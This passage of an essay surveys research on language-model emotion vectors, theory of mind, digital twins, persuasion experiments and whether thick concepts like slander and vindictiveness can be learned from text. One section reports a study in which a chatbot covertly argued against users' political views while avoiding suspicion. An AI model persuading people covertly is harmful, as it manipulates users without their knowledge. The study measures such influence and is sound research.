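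Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that the vectors influence what Claude writes but deny that this makes them functional emotions. Their account of emotion doesn't require a body or conscious feeling. In their view, emotions mainly interpret a situation in light of its context and reorganise the whole system in response. Someone who becomes afraid attends more narrowly to the threat, decides faster, remembers differently and gets ready to flee, and these changes last for a while.

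They think the evidence on the first function is mixed. Claude does respond flexibly to context, but they note that in people, the same emotion produces different brain activity across individuals and occasions. So to them, a consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what the word "fear" means than a state of fear.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and the method would produce an average even if the individual cases varied a great deal. On any one occasion, such as reading a message about betrayal, several vectors are active to different degrees. A consistent average is therefore compatible with the kind of variation Goldenberg and Gross describe. But they are right that finding such a vector doesn't by itself show that the model is in an emotional state, since the same method could extract a vector for hunger.

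On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's computation has a fixed structure, so an emotion vector can't narrow its attention, speed up its decisions or change how it weighs new information; it changes the next words, as any other feature of the context would. But a language model with a fixed structure can still process information in different ways. The weight it gives each earlier word depends on its current activity, so adding an emotion vector could change what it attends to. It does the same amount of computing for each word, but it can write more or less reasoning before it answers. The "unsettled" and "hysterical" vectors, for instance, were active in training transcripts in which the model kept rechecking its answer, though it isn't known whether they caused the rechecking.

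The psychologists' proposed test is therefore a good one, even though their negative verdict is premature. They would accept that a language model has emotions if its emotion-like representations caused lasting, coordinated changes in attention, processing speed and the likelihood of different responses. They compare this to a crowd, whose fear is spread over many people but can still focus the crowd's attention and speed up its decisions. The hardest requirement for Claude to meet is that the changes last, since Anthropic's researchers found no persistent state. They answer that it may be wrong to expect persistence from a system that can look up its earlier states when needed. If the same emotion concept becomes active again at every step, Claude could behave consistently for a whole conversation without a lasting state.

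Zare is more favourable than Goldenberg and Gross, accepting the term "functional emotions" and concluding that language models have a limited but genuine form of emotional organisation. Zare bases this conclusion partly on standards that philosophers have proposed for deciding whether a model really represents a belief. One standard requires the representation to affect behaviour. The emotion vectors clearly do this, though the steering experiments don't show that they coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act as emotions do. Another requires the representation to be coherent, which includes staying the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Nobody has tested this systematically for emotions. A third standard, accuracy, doesn't apply to emotions, because they aren't true or false as beliefs are. The closest equivalent is whether the emotion is appropriate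 to the situation, and judging that requires a view about how one ought to respond.

### Theory, simulation or neither?

According to theory-theory, Ruth infers Dan's shame from what she knows about people, while simulation theory says she uses her own capacity for shame. Anthropic's results have something in common with both accounts.

Anthropic's plain-language summary compares the model to a method actor who gets inside a character's head, which suggests that the model simulates the character. The vectors that represent a character's desperation in a story also change what the assistant does. This overlap resembles the idea that people use their own capacity for disgust to recognise disgust in others.

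But people who simulate others' feelings start from a capacity they already have. Ruth could feel shame before she wondered about Dan. The model instead started by learning to predict the emotions of the people it read about. Developers later trained it to play an assistant, and in that role it drew on what it had learned about those people. It had no emotions of its own to start from, at least none that these methods could find.

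That fits theory-theory better, especially Alison Gopnik's claim that people understand their own minds by applying the same theory they apply to others. Claude's emotion vectors are likewise not specific to the assistant. The belief-tracking mechanism looks more like theory, or even simple record-keeping. It tracks who handled what and who could see whom, and nothing in it resembles imagining oneself in Ben's place.

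Yet Ruth can use a theory of shame to understand Dan without becoming more inclined to leave the table herself, whereas increasing the activity of an emotion vector in Claude changes Claude's choices. This evidence applies mainly to the present-speaker vectors, because the vectors used for steering came from stories and are more similar to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones. The other-speaker vectors could work more like the separate model of another mind that Yudkowsky imagined, although they also include some of the present speaker's reaction.

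Goldman and Sripada looked for paired losses to decide between simulation theory and theory-theory. N.K., whose brain damage reduced his own disgust, also had trouble recognising it in others. The equivalent experiment would remove a language model's "disgust" vector and test whether the model became worse both at expressing disgust when playing a character and at recognising it in a story. Finding both losses would not tell us which theory describes the model better. Simulation theory predicts both, but theory-theorists can explain them too. Their explanation of N.K. is that knowledge about disgust sits next to the machinery that produces it, which needs no extra assumption in a language model because the same vector appears to do both jobs.

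## How well do AI systems trained mostly on text read and predict people?

Researchers measure how accurately models read and predict people by giving the models tests, or by letting them talk to people and seeing what the people do. Finding an emotion vector inside a model doesn't tell us how accurate it is. The results range from more accurate than every human participant to worse than a guess that ignores the person. Much of the difference comes from whether the model has to predict people in general or a particular person.

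### Changing people's minds

The newest experiments are about persuasion. Knowing what someone believes and cares about helps in persuading them, so persuasion looks like a good test of social skill. It also has no answer key that a model could have memorised.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when it could raise the topic without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved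 opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21.

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in its group never had a conversation in which it mentioned the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. If the whole effect came from the other six in ten, it would still average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. A few passing remarks are also a much weaker treatment than a whole conversation. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how rarely people discuss policy than of how well a chatbot reads them.

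*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions about 14 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them about 8. The researchers then recruited canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

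This is a real outcome, but the AI may not have won by understanding people better. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them review their earlier conversations, see what the AI would have said in their place and practise against it. Across the human and AI groups in the policy experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

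So success in these conversations depended mainly on supplying information, which takes little insight into the listener. Still, the AI could match elite debaters even when slowed down, which is impressive. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they rated it higher on everything else too, perhaps because it had convinced them.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

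### Knowing what is acceptable

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models know unwritten social rules. In its data, 555 Americans had rated how appropriate 37 behaviours are in 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each person had rated 50 of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for every combination and was off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any participant's own ratings. Three later models had to answer in whole numbers, as the participants had, and were still closer to the average ratings than at least 96% of participants.

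The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Suppose five people rate the appropriateness of crying on a bus at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A system that answers 4 matches the average exactly, while the five people differ from it by 1.2 points on average, even though none of them has made a mistake. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates appropriateness is largely estimating a shared standard. That is plausible, but they didn't ask people to estimate the average.

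Suppose the system has to guess what each of the five said. If it answers 4 every time, it will be off by 1.2 points on average, no better than they were. Individual quirks cancel out in an average, so a model trained on the writing of millions of people is well placed to predict it, but predicting one person's answer requires information about that person's quirks.

The models tended to err in the same direction (correlations of 0.29 to 0.60), so a second model is a poor check on the first. People rated reading in church at 6.4, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low. The researchers suggest that the models treated this as reading a book during the service, while people thought of hymns and prayers. All four models also underrated mumbling at the cinema, which sounds bad but is the considerate way to talk there.

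### Emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the original validation studies, many of them students, averaged 56%.

| What the test asks for | What makes an answer correct | Models | People |
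|---|---|---|---|
| the best action for someone in a distressing situation | experts' judgement | 78% | 52% |
| the emotion someone most likely feels, or its likely cause | appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| two emotions that fit a longer description | typical signs of each emotion, from theory and data | 85% | 67% |
| helpful thoughts after a setback at work | a list of healthy and unhealthy coping strategies | 86% | 56% |
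| how to handle another person's emotion at work | a theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

In one question, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The expected answer is relief. A high score shows that a model agrees with psychologists about how emotions usually work, which is useful knowledge and more than many people have. But the question gives no other details about Alfonso, and if the supervisor were also his oldest friend, sadness might be the better answer. *The Personalization Trap* (2025), which uses two of these tests to study how stored user profiles affect models, notes that the correct answers should not vary with the user's profile.

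The tests also measure what someone can do at their best. People who know how to calm a crying colleague may still do it badly when they are tired or late for a meeting. Schlegel and colleagues think AI could have an advantage here, since it doesn't get tired. But picking the right option from a list doesn't show that a model would notice, in the middle of a long conversation about something else, that the user needed calming.

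### Keeping track of what others believe

The debate about theory of mind in language models began in 2023, when Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests designed for children, although nobody had trained them to. In one test, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn, and the model must predict what she thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to these tests could make GPT-3.5 fail. When the bag was transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she expected chocolate. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people or better on most of a wider set of tests, but not at recognising a faux pas. The same year, the SimpleToM benchmark showed that models could identify what a person believed yet fail to use it to predict what the person would do.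 In one of its stories, a shopper picks up a can of crisps, unaware that they are mouldy. Models usually answered correctly that she didn't know about the mould, but they often failed to predict that she would pay for the can, and did even worse at judging whether paying was reasonable.

Later tests use computer-generated stories, so that models can't have seen them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on one such test, and further training on stories of this kind raised accuracy by about 27 points. The survey also describes a test in which models play characters and state their thoughts before each line. Even strong models did worse than people on it, especially at understanding false beliefs. Other researchers test actions instead of answers to questions. *EnactToM* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can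 use theory of mind in a simulated environment.

These results are a poor guide to today's best systems. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and the models tested for emotional intelligence are about as old. The persuasion experiments used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, but none of the studies discussed here tested the strongest models of late 2026. Models have improved so much at other kinds of reasoning that the best ones may now easily answer the questions about mouldy crisps and transparent bags. It is less clear that they have improved at predicting individuals, because newer models have not reliably beaten older ones at this.

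### From people in general to one person

A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about one real person and prompted to answer questions as that person would. Early results looked very good. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's answers to a large survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

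Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then tested twins on new questions. They gave a model each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, one given no information about them scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but their answers still correlated with the people's at only about 0.20.

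Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can score well while knowing little about its person. They compared models with a guess that gives everyone the average of what the other participants said. The guess won in all four sets of data:

| Whose answers | Language model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| participants in the studies by Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 |
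| the same pool of people, in an earlier survey | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| American voters in 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| participants in 40 social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The average has an advantage over the models because it is based on real answers to the same question, which the models didn't have. But it contains no information about the individual, so a good model of someone should predict their answers more accurately.

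Some of what the models missed is unpredictable, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question a few weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used such repeated answers to break down how people differ from the average. About 39% of the variation was noise that did not last from one occasion to the next. Another 6% came from general tendencies, such as giving higher answers than other people to most questions. The remaining 55% came from lasting reactions to particular questions. Carla, for instance, might be more forgiving than most people in general but unusually unforgiving about promotions. The model captured about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the reactions to particular questions. People's own earlier answers captured 58% of those reactions, so much of this variation was predictable.

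It isn't clear whether the models lacked the relevant information or failed to use it. The model captured about a quarter of these particular reactions on ten questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. This suggests that it does better when the information it has about someone bears on the question. But a simple statistical program that used the same records explained 15% of the variation in the earlier survey, while the model explained 5%. The comparison isn't fair, because the program was also trained on other people's answers to each question, but it shows that the records contained more information than the model extracted.

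Newer models and extra training did not solve the problem. On the questions from Peng and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the variation between people than the older GPT-4.1 did. Two models that developers had trained further on people's answers captured less of what set each person apart than before that training.

Richer information may help more. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that interview-based twins scored 0.83 on the large survey, against 0.74 for a version with only demographic facts. An interview lets people explain what matters to them, as Amir does when he describes Carla. His message may be more useful for predicting what she will do next than 500 answers about her personality would be. But unless he includes something particular to Carla, a model will probably predict what people in her position usually do.

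### What people say they feel

The emotional intelligence tests use invented characters whose feelings follow from a theory. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which real people named their own emotions. It hides the emotion words and asks models to fill them in. In one post, someone who has got a part in a film is scared that the director will discover they can't act. The missing word, "afraid", is hard to guess for anyone who expects good news to make people happy.

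The posts used 251 different emotion words. GPT-4o, the best of the large models, guessed the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar posts with their answers. The researchers also broke each word down into basic emotions such as fear and joy, so that "angry" and "furious" would count as a match. GPT-4o then matched 39% of the time, or 44% with the four examples. Showing it the full post instead of an excerpt made no difference. Models overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", while people more often wrote that they were happy, scared, sad or tired.

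These scores understate how well the models do, because several words can fit the same post. For 213 posts where the model's word differed in basic emotion from the writer's, three experts on emotion chose between the two words without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. All three agreed on only about a third of the posts.

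The experts judged only which word suited the text better, so their choices don't show that the model understands the writers' feelings as well as the writers do. They often chose the model's word because it was more specific or fitted the definition of an emotion, and the writer's because it suited the details of the story. Someone who writes "sad" where a psychologist would write "disheartened" may be choosing words carelessly or may simply be sad, and neither the experts nor the model can tell which from the post. The test therefore measures how well a model guesses the words people choose for their feelings, which is close to knowing what they feel but not the same.

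### Expecting people to be too sensible

Most people would take £3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of £4,000, even though the gamble is worth £3,200 on average. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues asked language models to predict people's choices between gambles and found that the models expected people to follow the averages much more closely than they do. When the models instead inferred what someone wanted from her choices, they reached similar conclusions to people, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. The models had apparently learned more about how people explain each other's behaviour than about how people behave.

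Later work found similar errors. In experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that models playing human participants showed many of the expected biases but came closer to the best possible decisions than people did. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tended to correctly answer factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. The twins also did not show two well-known quirks of human choice, in which adding an option changes which of the original options people prefer.

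One possible cause is that models predict people partly by working out what the models themselves would choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason step by step before answering choose more rationally than those that don't, and by default pick the option with the highest expected gain. If such a model predicted people from its own choices, it would make the mistake Yudkowsky warned about, putting itself in the place of a mind that works differently. These studies don't show that this happens, and a model could instead have picked up the bias from textbooks.

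The error would matter to Amir. Once Carla knows that he can disprove her story, the sensible thing for her to do is to drop it quietly. A system that predicts sensible behavior might therefore advise him to confront her with the figures publicly, and be wrong about how she would react to the humiliation. The twins were also more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, a bias that would not help here.

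### Did the models memorise the tests?

Sceptics object that models may do well because the tests, or discussions of them, were in their training data. This is probably true of some results. In Ullman's transparent-bag test, GPT-3.5 gave the answer that fits the usual version of the question. Peng and colleagues found something similar with the default effect, people's tendency to stick with the option already selected. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic textbook experiment but not in a new one. They had probably learned the published finding rather than how people treat defaults.

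Memorisation explains the emotional intelligence scores less well. Anyone can download the questions for the first three tests in the table, but those for the fourth are under copyright, so Schlegel and colleagues could only summarise them. Copyright doesn't guarantee that the questions stayed out of the training data, but if the models had mainly remembered answers, we would expect their lead over people to be larger on the public tests. It was 18 to 26 points on those and 30 on the copyrighted one.

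Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, with answers, and gave both versions to 467 people. The new questions were about as hard as the old ones overall, though some of the new tests were much easier than the originals and others were harder. People who did well on one version tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.46). Other participants judged that 88% of the new situations were not close copies of any original. ChatGPT-4 could not have written these tests just by memorising an answer key, but it could have done so with a good knowledge of psychology textbooks.

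A related objection is that many of these tests score models by how closely they agree with a consensus, which is a more serious problem for some subjects than others. Whether it is acceptable to sing on a bus depends largely on what people think about singing on buses, so predicting the average opinion gives most of the answer. But Joan's feelings don't depend on what most people would expect her to feel, so a model could match the consensus perfectly and still be wrong about her.

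Tests against real outcomes avoid both objections, since nobody can memorise how much a stranger will donate next week. Their results are evidence that the models are good at influencing people in general, at least for a while. But the twins' answers in new studies are real outcomes too, and those were mostly disappointing. The human competition was also fairly weak, consisting of strangers, students and paid participants. None of these studies compared the models with someone who knew the person well, such as a sister, who might do badly on all five emotional intelligence tests and still predict that person's behaviour accurately.

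## Can slander and vindictiveness be learned from descriptions alone?

Philosophers have long argued about whether someone can learn a community's words for wrongdoing without sharing its values. Carla's sister might predict everything Carla does and still refuse to call it slander. Slander and vindictiveness are useful test cases because slander depends mostly on facts that other people can check, while vindictiveness depends on a motive that they usually can't see.

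A system has the concept of slander if it can explain what slander is and how changing the facts would change whether a statement is slander. Applying the concept is harder, because the evidence in real cases is incomplete. A system could slander someone without being able to explain the concept or apply it.

### What makes a story slander

Slander is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, which a speaker makes to a third party and is at fault for making. Lawyers traditionally use the word only for speech and call the written kind libel, but in everyday use it covers both. Carla's story about Joan's sales figures has every element. If we change one at a time, we get something else:

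| What changes | What Carla has done instead |
|---|---|
| Joan really did falsify the figures | exposed her, perhaps out of spite |
| Carla says it only to Joan | accused or insulted her |
| Carla says it in a comic speech, and everyone knows it is a joke | teased her, perhaps cruelly |
| Carla missed the meeting and misread the figures | made an honest mistake, perhaps a careless one |

Most of this can be learned from text. Each change concerns what is true, who heard the story, or what somebody believed, and language models can track these in at least simple stories. People also write a lot about these distinctions, such as when they argue over whether a remark was only a joke.

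Two of the elements require more than keeping track of facts. One is fault, which here depends on how carefully Carla should have checked the figures before she accused a colleague. English courts traditionally held people liable even for innocent mistakes, whereas American law generally requires at least carelessness. If the target is a public figure, it requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

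The other is damage, which depends on what people disapprove of. For decades, New York courts treated a false claim that someone was gay as so obviously damaging that the victim did not have to prove any financial loss. In 2012, a state appeals court overruled those decisions because attitudes had changed. To apply the concept of slander, a learner must therefore know what a particular community disapproves of at a particular time.

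### Why motive is harder to learn

A vindictive person has a lasting wish to harm someone in return for a real or imagined injury, beyond what justice or deterrence calls for. Brief anger and fair punishment are therefore not vindictive. Two people can do the same thing with only one of them acting vindictively.

Suppose Joan finds out what Carla has been saying and files a formal complaint. Before the complaint, we think it equally likely that Joan is vindictive and that she only wants to deter Carla from doing it again. A vindictive person in her position would complain openly with probability 0.9, and someone who wanted deterrence with probability 0.8. The complaint raises the probability that Joan is vindictive from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, so we learn almost nothing about her motive from it.

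Suppose Joan instead secretly deletes Carla's client notes and makes it look like a computer fault. She would lose her job if anyone found out. The deletion can't deter Carla, who thinks it was an accident. If a vindictive person would do this with probability 0.5 and someone who wanted deterrence with probability 0.05, this one act raises the probability of vindictiveness from 50% to 91%. It would take twenty open acts like the complaint to reach 91%, even if each counted as independent evidence.

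The result also depends on the starting probability that Joan is vindictive. If only one in twenty people in her position is vindictive, the secret deletion raises that probability to just 34%.

The likelihoods are invented, but the calculation shows why more data may not help. A learner could read about thousands of complaints, lawsuits and angry replies and still be unable to tell revenge from deterrence, because both motives produce them. It needs cases in which the two motives lead to different behaviour, but many of these happen in secret, so colleagues rarely see them.

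Writing can reveal slander and vindictiveness that people hide in ordinary social life. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago loses a promotion to Cassio and then persuades Othello that his wife is sleeping with Cassio. The other characters call Iago honest, but the audience hears him plan the lie when he is alone on stage. Novels, confessions and court records also reveal hidden acts and thoughts. A language model's training text describes far more secret revenge than most people will ever come across.

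However, the texts a learner reads are a skewed sample. Revenge makes a good plot, so it is more common in fiction than in real workplaces, and a learner that ignored this would overestimate how common it is. Defendants have reasons to lie about their motives. People are also more willing to call a former husband vindictive than to call themselves vindictive. Even complete access to someone's thoughts may not reveal their motive. Iago gives several reasons for hating Othello, but Samuel Taylor Coleridge thought Iago was hunting for motives he didn't have.

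Carla's motive is harder to judge than Joan's because ambition could also explain what she did. She may hope the company will take the promotion away from Joan and give it to her, in which case harming Joan is only a means. Vindictiveness would be a more likely explanation if Joan moved to another firm and Carla sent the story there, because Carla would no longer have a job to win.

### McDowell's outsider

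Nobody can apply the definition of vindictiveness above without judging how much harm in return is just. Vindictiveness is therefore what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1985. Other thick concepts include cruel, courageous and lewd. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate without describing much.

Thick concepts would be easy to learn from descriptions if each one matched some neutral description. Rudeness seems to be such a concept. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that nobody can consistently accept that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect and deny that it is rude. R. M. Hare, one of her opponents, thought that a thick word combines a description, which settles what the word applies to, with an attitude that speakers could in principle drop. On either view, someone who had learned the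 description could recognise new cases.

In 1981, John McDowell argued that this can't be right, at least for views like Hare's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument. Suppose a neutral description picks out everything a community calls lewd. Then an outsider who could not imagine sharing the community's sexual morality could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thinks she could not, so he concludes that there is no such description.

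The argument depends on how hard it is for an outsider to see what vindictive acts have in common. A vindictive person might sue a neighbour over a hedge, leave one son a single pound in a will, or give a wedding toast that mentions the groom's first wife. From the outside, these acts bear little resemblance to one another, or to deleting a colleague's notes. Many philosophers who accept McDowell's argument think the acts are similar only in evaluative respects, a claim known as shapelessness. If shapelessness is true, an outsider could never find the pattern by collecting more neutral facts.

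Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* traces McDowell's argument to Ludwig Wittgenstein's work on following rules. Any list of past examples fits many different rules, so the list alone doesn't determine how to continue. A person who has seen ten vindictive acts must still work out what another act would have to share with them to count as vindictive.

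The argument is weakest in claiming that the outsider must fail, which rests mainly on intuition. People have had little success in stating neutral descriptions that match thick words. But they used "water" competently for centuries before anyone knew that water is H2O, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a neutral description could likewise match a thick word without being part of its meaning. A neural network might find a pattern that nobody could put into a sentence. Scanlon reports that Williams answered this kind of suggestion by saying we have no reason to expect such a description to exist. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that no pattern exists.

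### Williams's anthropologist

Williams agreed with McDowell that a complete outsider would fail, but did not think one has to be an insider. Anthropologists learn to use the words of societies whose values they reject. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams thought an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the evaluative point of a word such as "chaste". She has to imagine accepting that point to anticipate how people will use the word.

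Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, explains that such an observer can learn enough about a society and its circumstances to see that its members' judgements are true, and even that they amount to knowledge, without making those judgements herself. Moore compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who reports that the villagers consider a woman chaste has mentioned their concept, but hasn't used it to praise her.

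Moore also draws an analogy with time. Before 1969, people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it and why they were right, but we can no longer truthfully say it ourselves, because we no longer occupy their point of view. The anthropologist is in a similar position with the villagers, except that ethical outlook separates her from them rather than time.

Moore adds in passing that people who have lost a thick concept can still make judgements with it while playing a role. A language model is in a similar position if the assistant is a character it plays. The model may call Carla's story slanderous while playing someone who objects to slander. But Moore is writing about people who once used the concept sincerely, and a language model may never have done so.

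The anthropologist has another advantage over a machine. She may think chastity pointless, but she has probably cared about loyalty or her reputation, and can use those concerns to understand what the villagers care about. Williams's example shows that a person can learn a thick concept without accepting the values behind it, but not that something with no values of its own could do so.

### Taking the concept apart

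Separabilists think that a thick concept divides into a descriptive part and an evaluative part, but many of them agree that McDowell's outsider would fail. Unlike Hare, they let the evaluation help determine what the word applies to. Stephan Burton, for instance, analyses "selfish" as roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The outsider can recognise when people put themselves first, but not which instances are bad.

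Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse a courageous act as one that involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of something good enough to outweigh that harm, and that is good for this reason. Someone who didn't know which goals are worth a risk couldn't tell courage from foolishness.

Similarly, a vindictive act is bad because it does more harm in return for an injury than is fair or useful as a deterrent. Someone who understood every part of this except what is fair might be unable to tell whether Joan's complaint was vindictive. To judge that, they would need only the description and a general grasp of good, bad and fair, not a special sensitivity to vindictiveness. To predict how other people use the word, they would only need to know what those people consider fair.

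Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, goes further and argues that the overall evaluation isn't part of a thick word's meaning. When someone calls a show lewd, their main point is normally that it is sexually explicit in a certain way. The speaker takes for granted that such things are bad, and listeners assume the speaker thinks so because most people who use the word do.

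Part of his evidence comes from people who reject the values behind a word. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint as such will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but also to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" Neither the denial nor the question asserts that Isolde is chaste, so if the praise were part of what the word asserts, she should have no objection to either. The praise seems instead to be a background assumption of all three. Speakers can also set the evaluation aside. In an example from Matti Eklund, someone says that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hopes that it will be lewd next year.

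Brent Kyle's reply keeps the evaluation in the word's meaning. If "chaste" means something good, a person who rejects the value will conclude that nobody is chaste. She will then avoid asking whether Isolde is, because the question suggests that Isolde might be. But Kyle needs a second explanation for her reluctance to deny that Isolde is chaste, namely that "not chaste" suggests "unchaste". Väyrynen's account explains both with one mechanism. It is less clear who is right about the carnival, because some people may hear the speaker as joking or using the word in a special sense.

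If Väyrynen is right, someone could know exactly what "vindictive" means without disapproving of vindictive people. Learning the word might still require knowledge of values, because his view allows the descriptive part of its meaning to contain evaluations of its own, such as the "fair" in the analysis above. He also accepts that thick words can rarely be paraphrased in neutral terms.

### What a reader can learn

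These views seem to disagree about whether a language model could learn what slander and vindictiveness are, but McDowell's outsider is not much like a language model. McDowell stipulates that she does not grasp the word's evaluative point, so she must rely on neutral features of the cases. A model's training data is full of evaluation. Along with the fact that someone deleted a colleague's notes, it includes "how could she?", the excuses, the apology and the friend who says it served the colleague right. If vindictive acts resemble each other only in evaluative ways, the text contains evidence about those resemblances too.

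McDowell's argument therefore counts only against learning thick concepts from neutral descriptions, not against learning them from text in general. A language model is closer to Williams's anthropologist, except that it is trained only on text, such as her notebooks, and has never lived in the village. Harry Collins's success among the physicists suggests that long exposure to a community's talk can teach someone to use its language well, though Collins also had a lifetime of other experience to draw on.

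The remaining dispute is whether representing other people's evaluations counts as grasping their point. If grasping the point of "slander" means caring about slander, a system that cares about nothing fails by definition, however well it classifies cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains McDowell's notion of mastery differently, as the ability to apply a word correctly to new cases and to recognise one's own errors. Experiments can measure this ability. A fair test would use cases that look unlike anything in the training data and compare the model's answers with those of people who know the community well. Existing tests of everyday social norms come close to this, and models do well on them.

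Such tests would miss a limit of predicting usage. When the New York court reconsidered whether being called gay damages a person, it had to decide whether to keep endorsing earlier judges' evaluation, not predict how they would have ruled. A system that only mentions a community's concepts, in Moore's sense, can report that people disagree and forecast which side will win. To use the concept in a disputed case, it would have to take a side. It might be able to do so by drawing on other values that people have written about, such as fairness and equal treatment, but its success could not be measured by agreement with past usage.

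### A model that wouldn't commit itself

Tests of faux pas give some evidence about how models apply concepts of this kind. A faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone because the speaker doesn't know something. In a standard example, Jill has just bought curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, says the curtains are horrible, and says she hopes Jill will replace them. To understand this as a faux pas, the reader must see both that Lisa shouldn't have said it and that she didn't know the curtains were new, since the remark would be an insult if she had known.

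In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave such stories to people and to several language models. GPT-4 did badly on them. It recognised that Lisa had said something she shouldn't have, but when asked whether she knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story.

Strictly speaking, that is true, but people infer that Lisa didn't know, because a friend who knew would hardly have said it. To test whether GPT-4 had missed this inference, the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 answered correctly. Strachan and colleagues conclude that it had drawn the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

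One of Meta's Llama 2 models had the opposite problem. It did better than people on the original test, but further testing suggested it was biased towards saying the speaker didn't know, whatever the story implied. So the model with the lower score may have understood the stories better. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, but the results are still a useful warning about how to score such tests.

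GPT-4 had the concept of a faux pas but did not apply it even when the evidence was good enough. The same caution would be right for Joan's formal complaint, which is consistent with both vindictiveness and deterrence. If Amir doesn't say that Carla looked at the figures, and the system therefore won't conclude that she is lying, its advice will be of little use. If it tells him that she is lying and she isn't, it has made a damaging false statement about her to a third party. It could avoid both mistakes by telling him how likely it is that she is lying and what would settle the question.

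### Holding a grudge in a game

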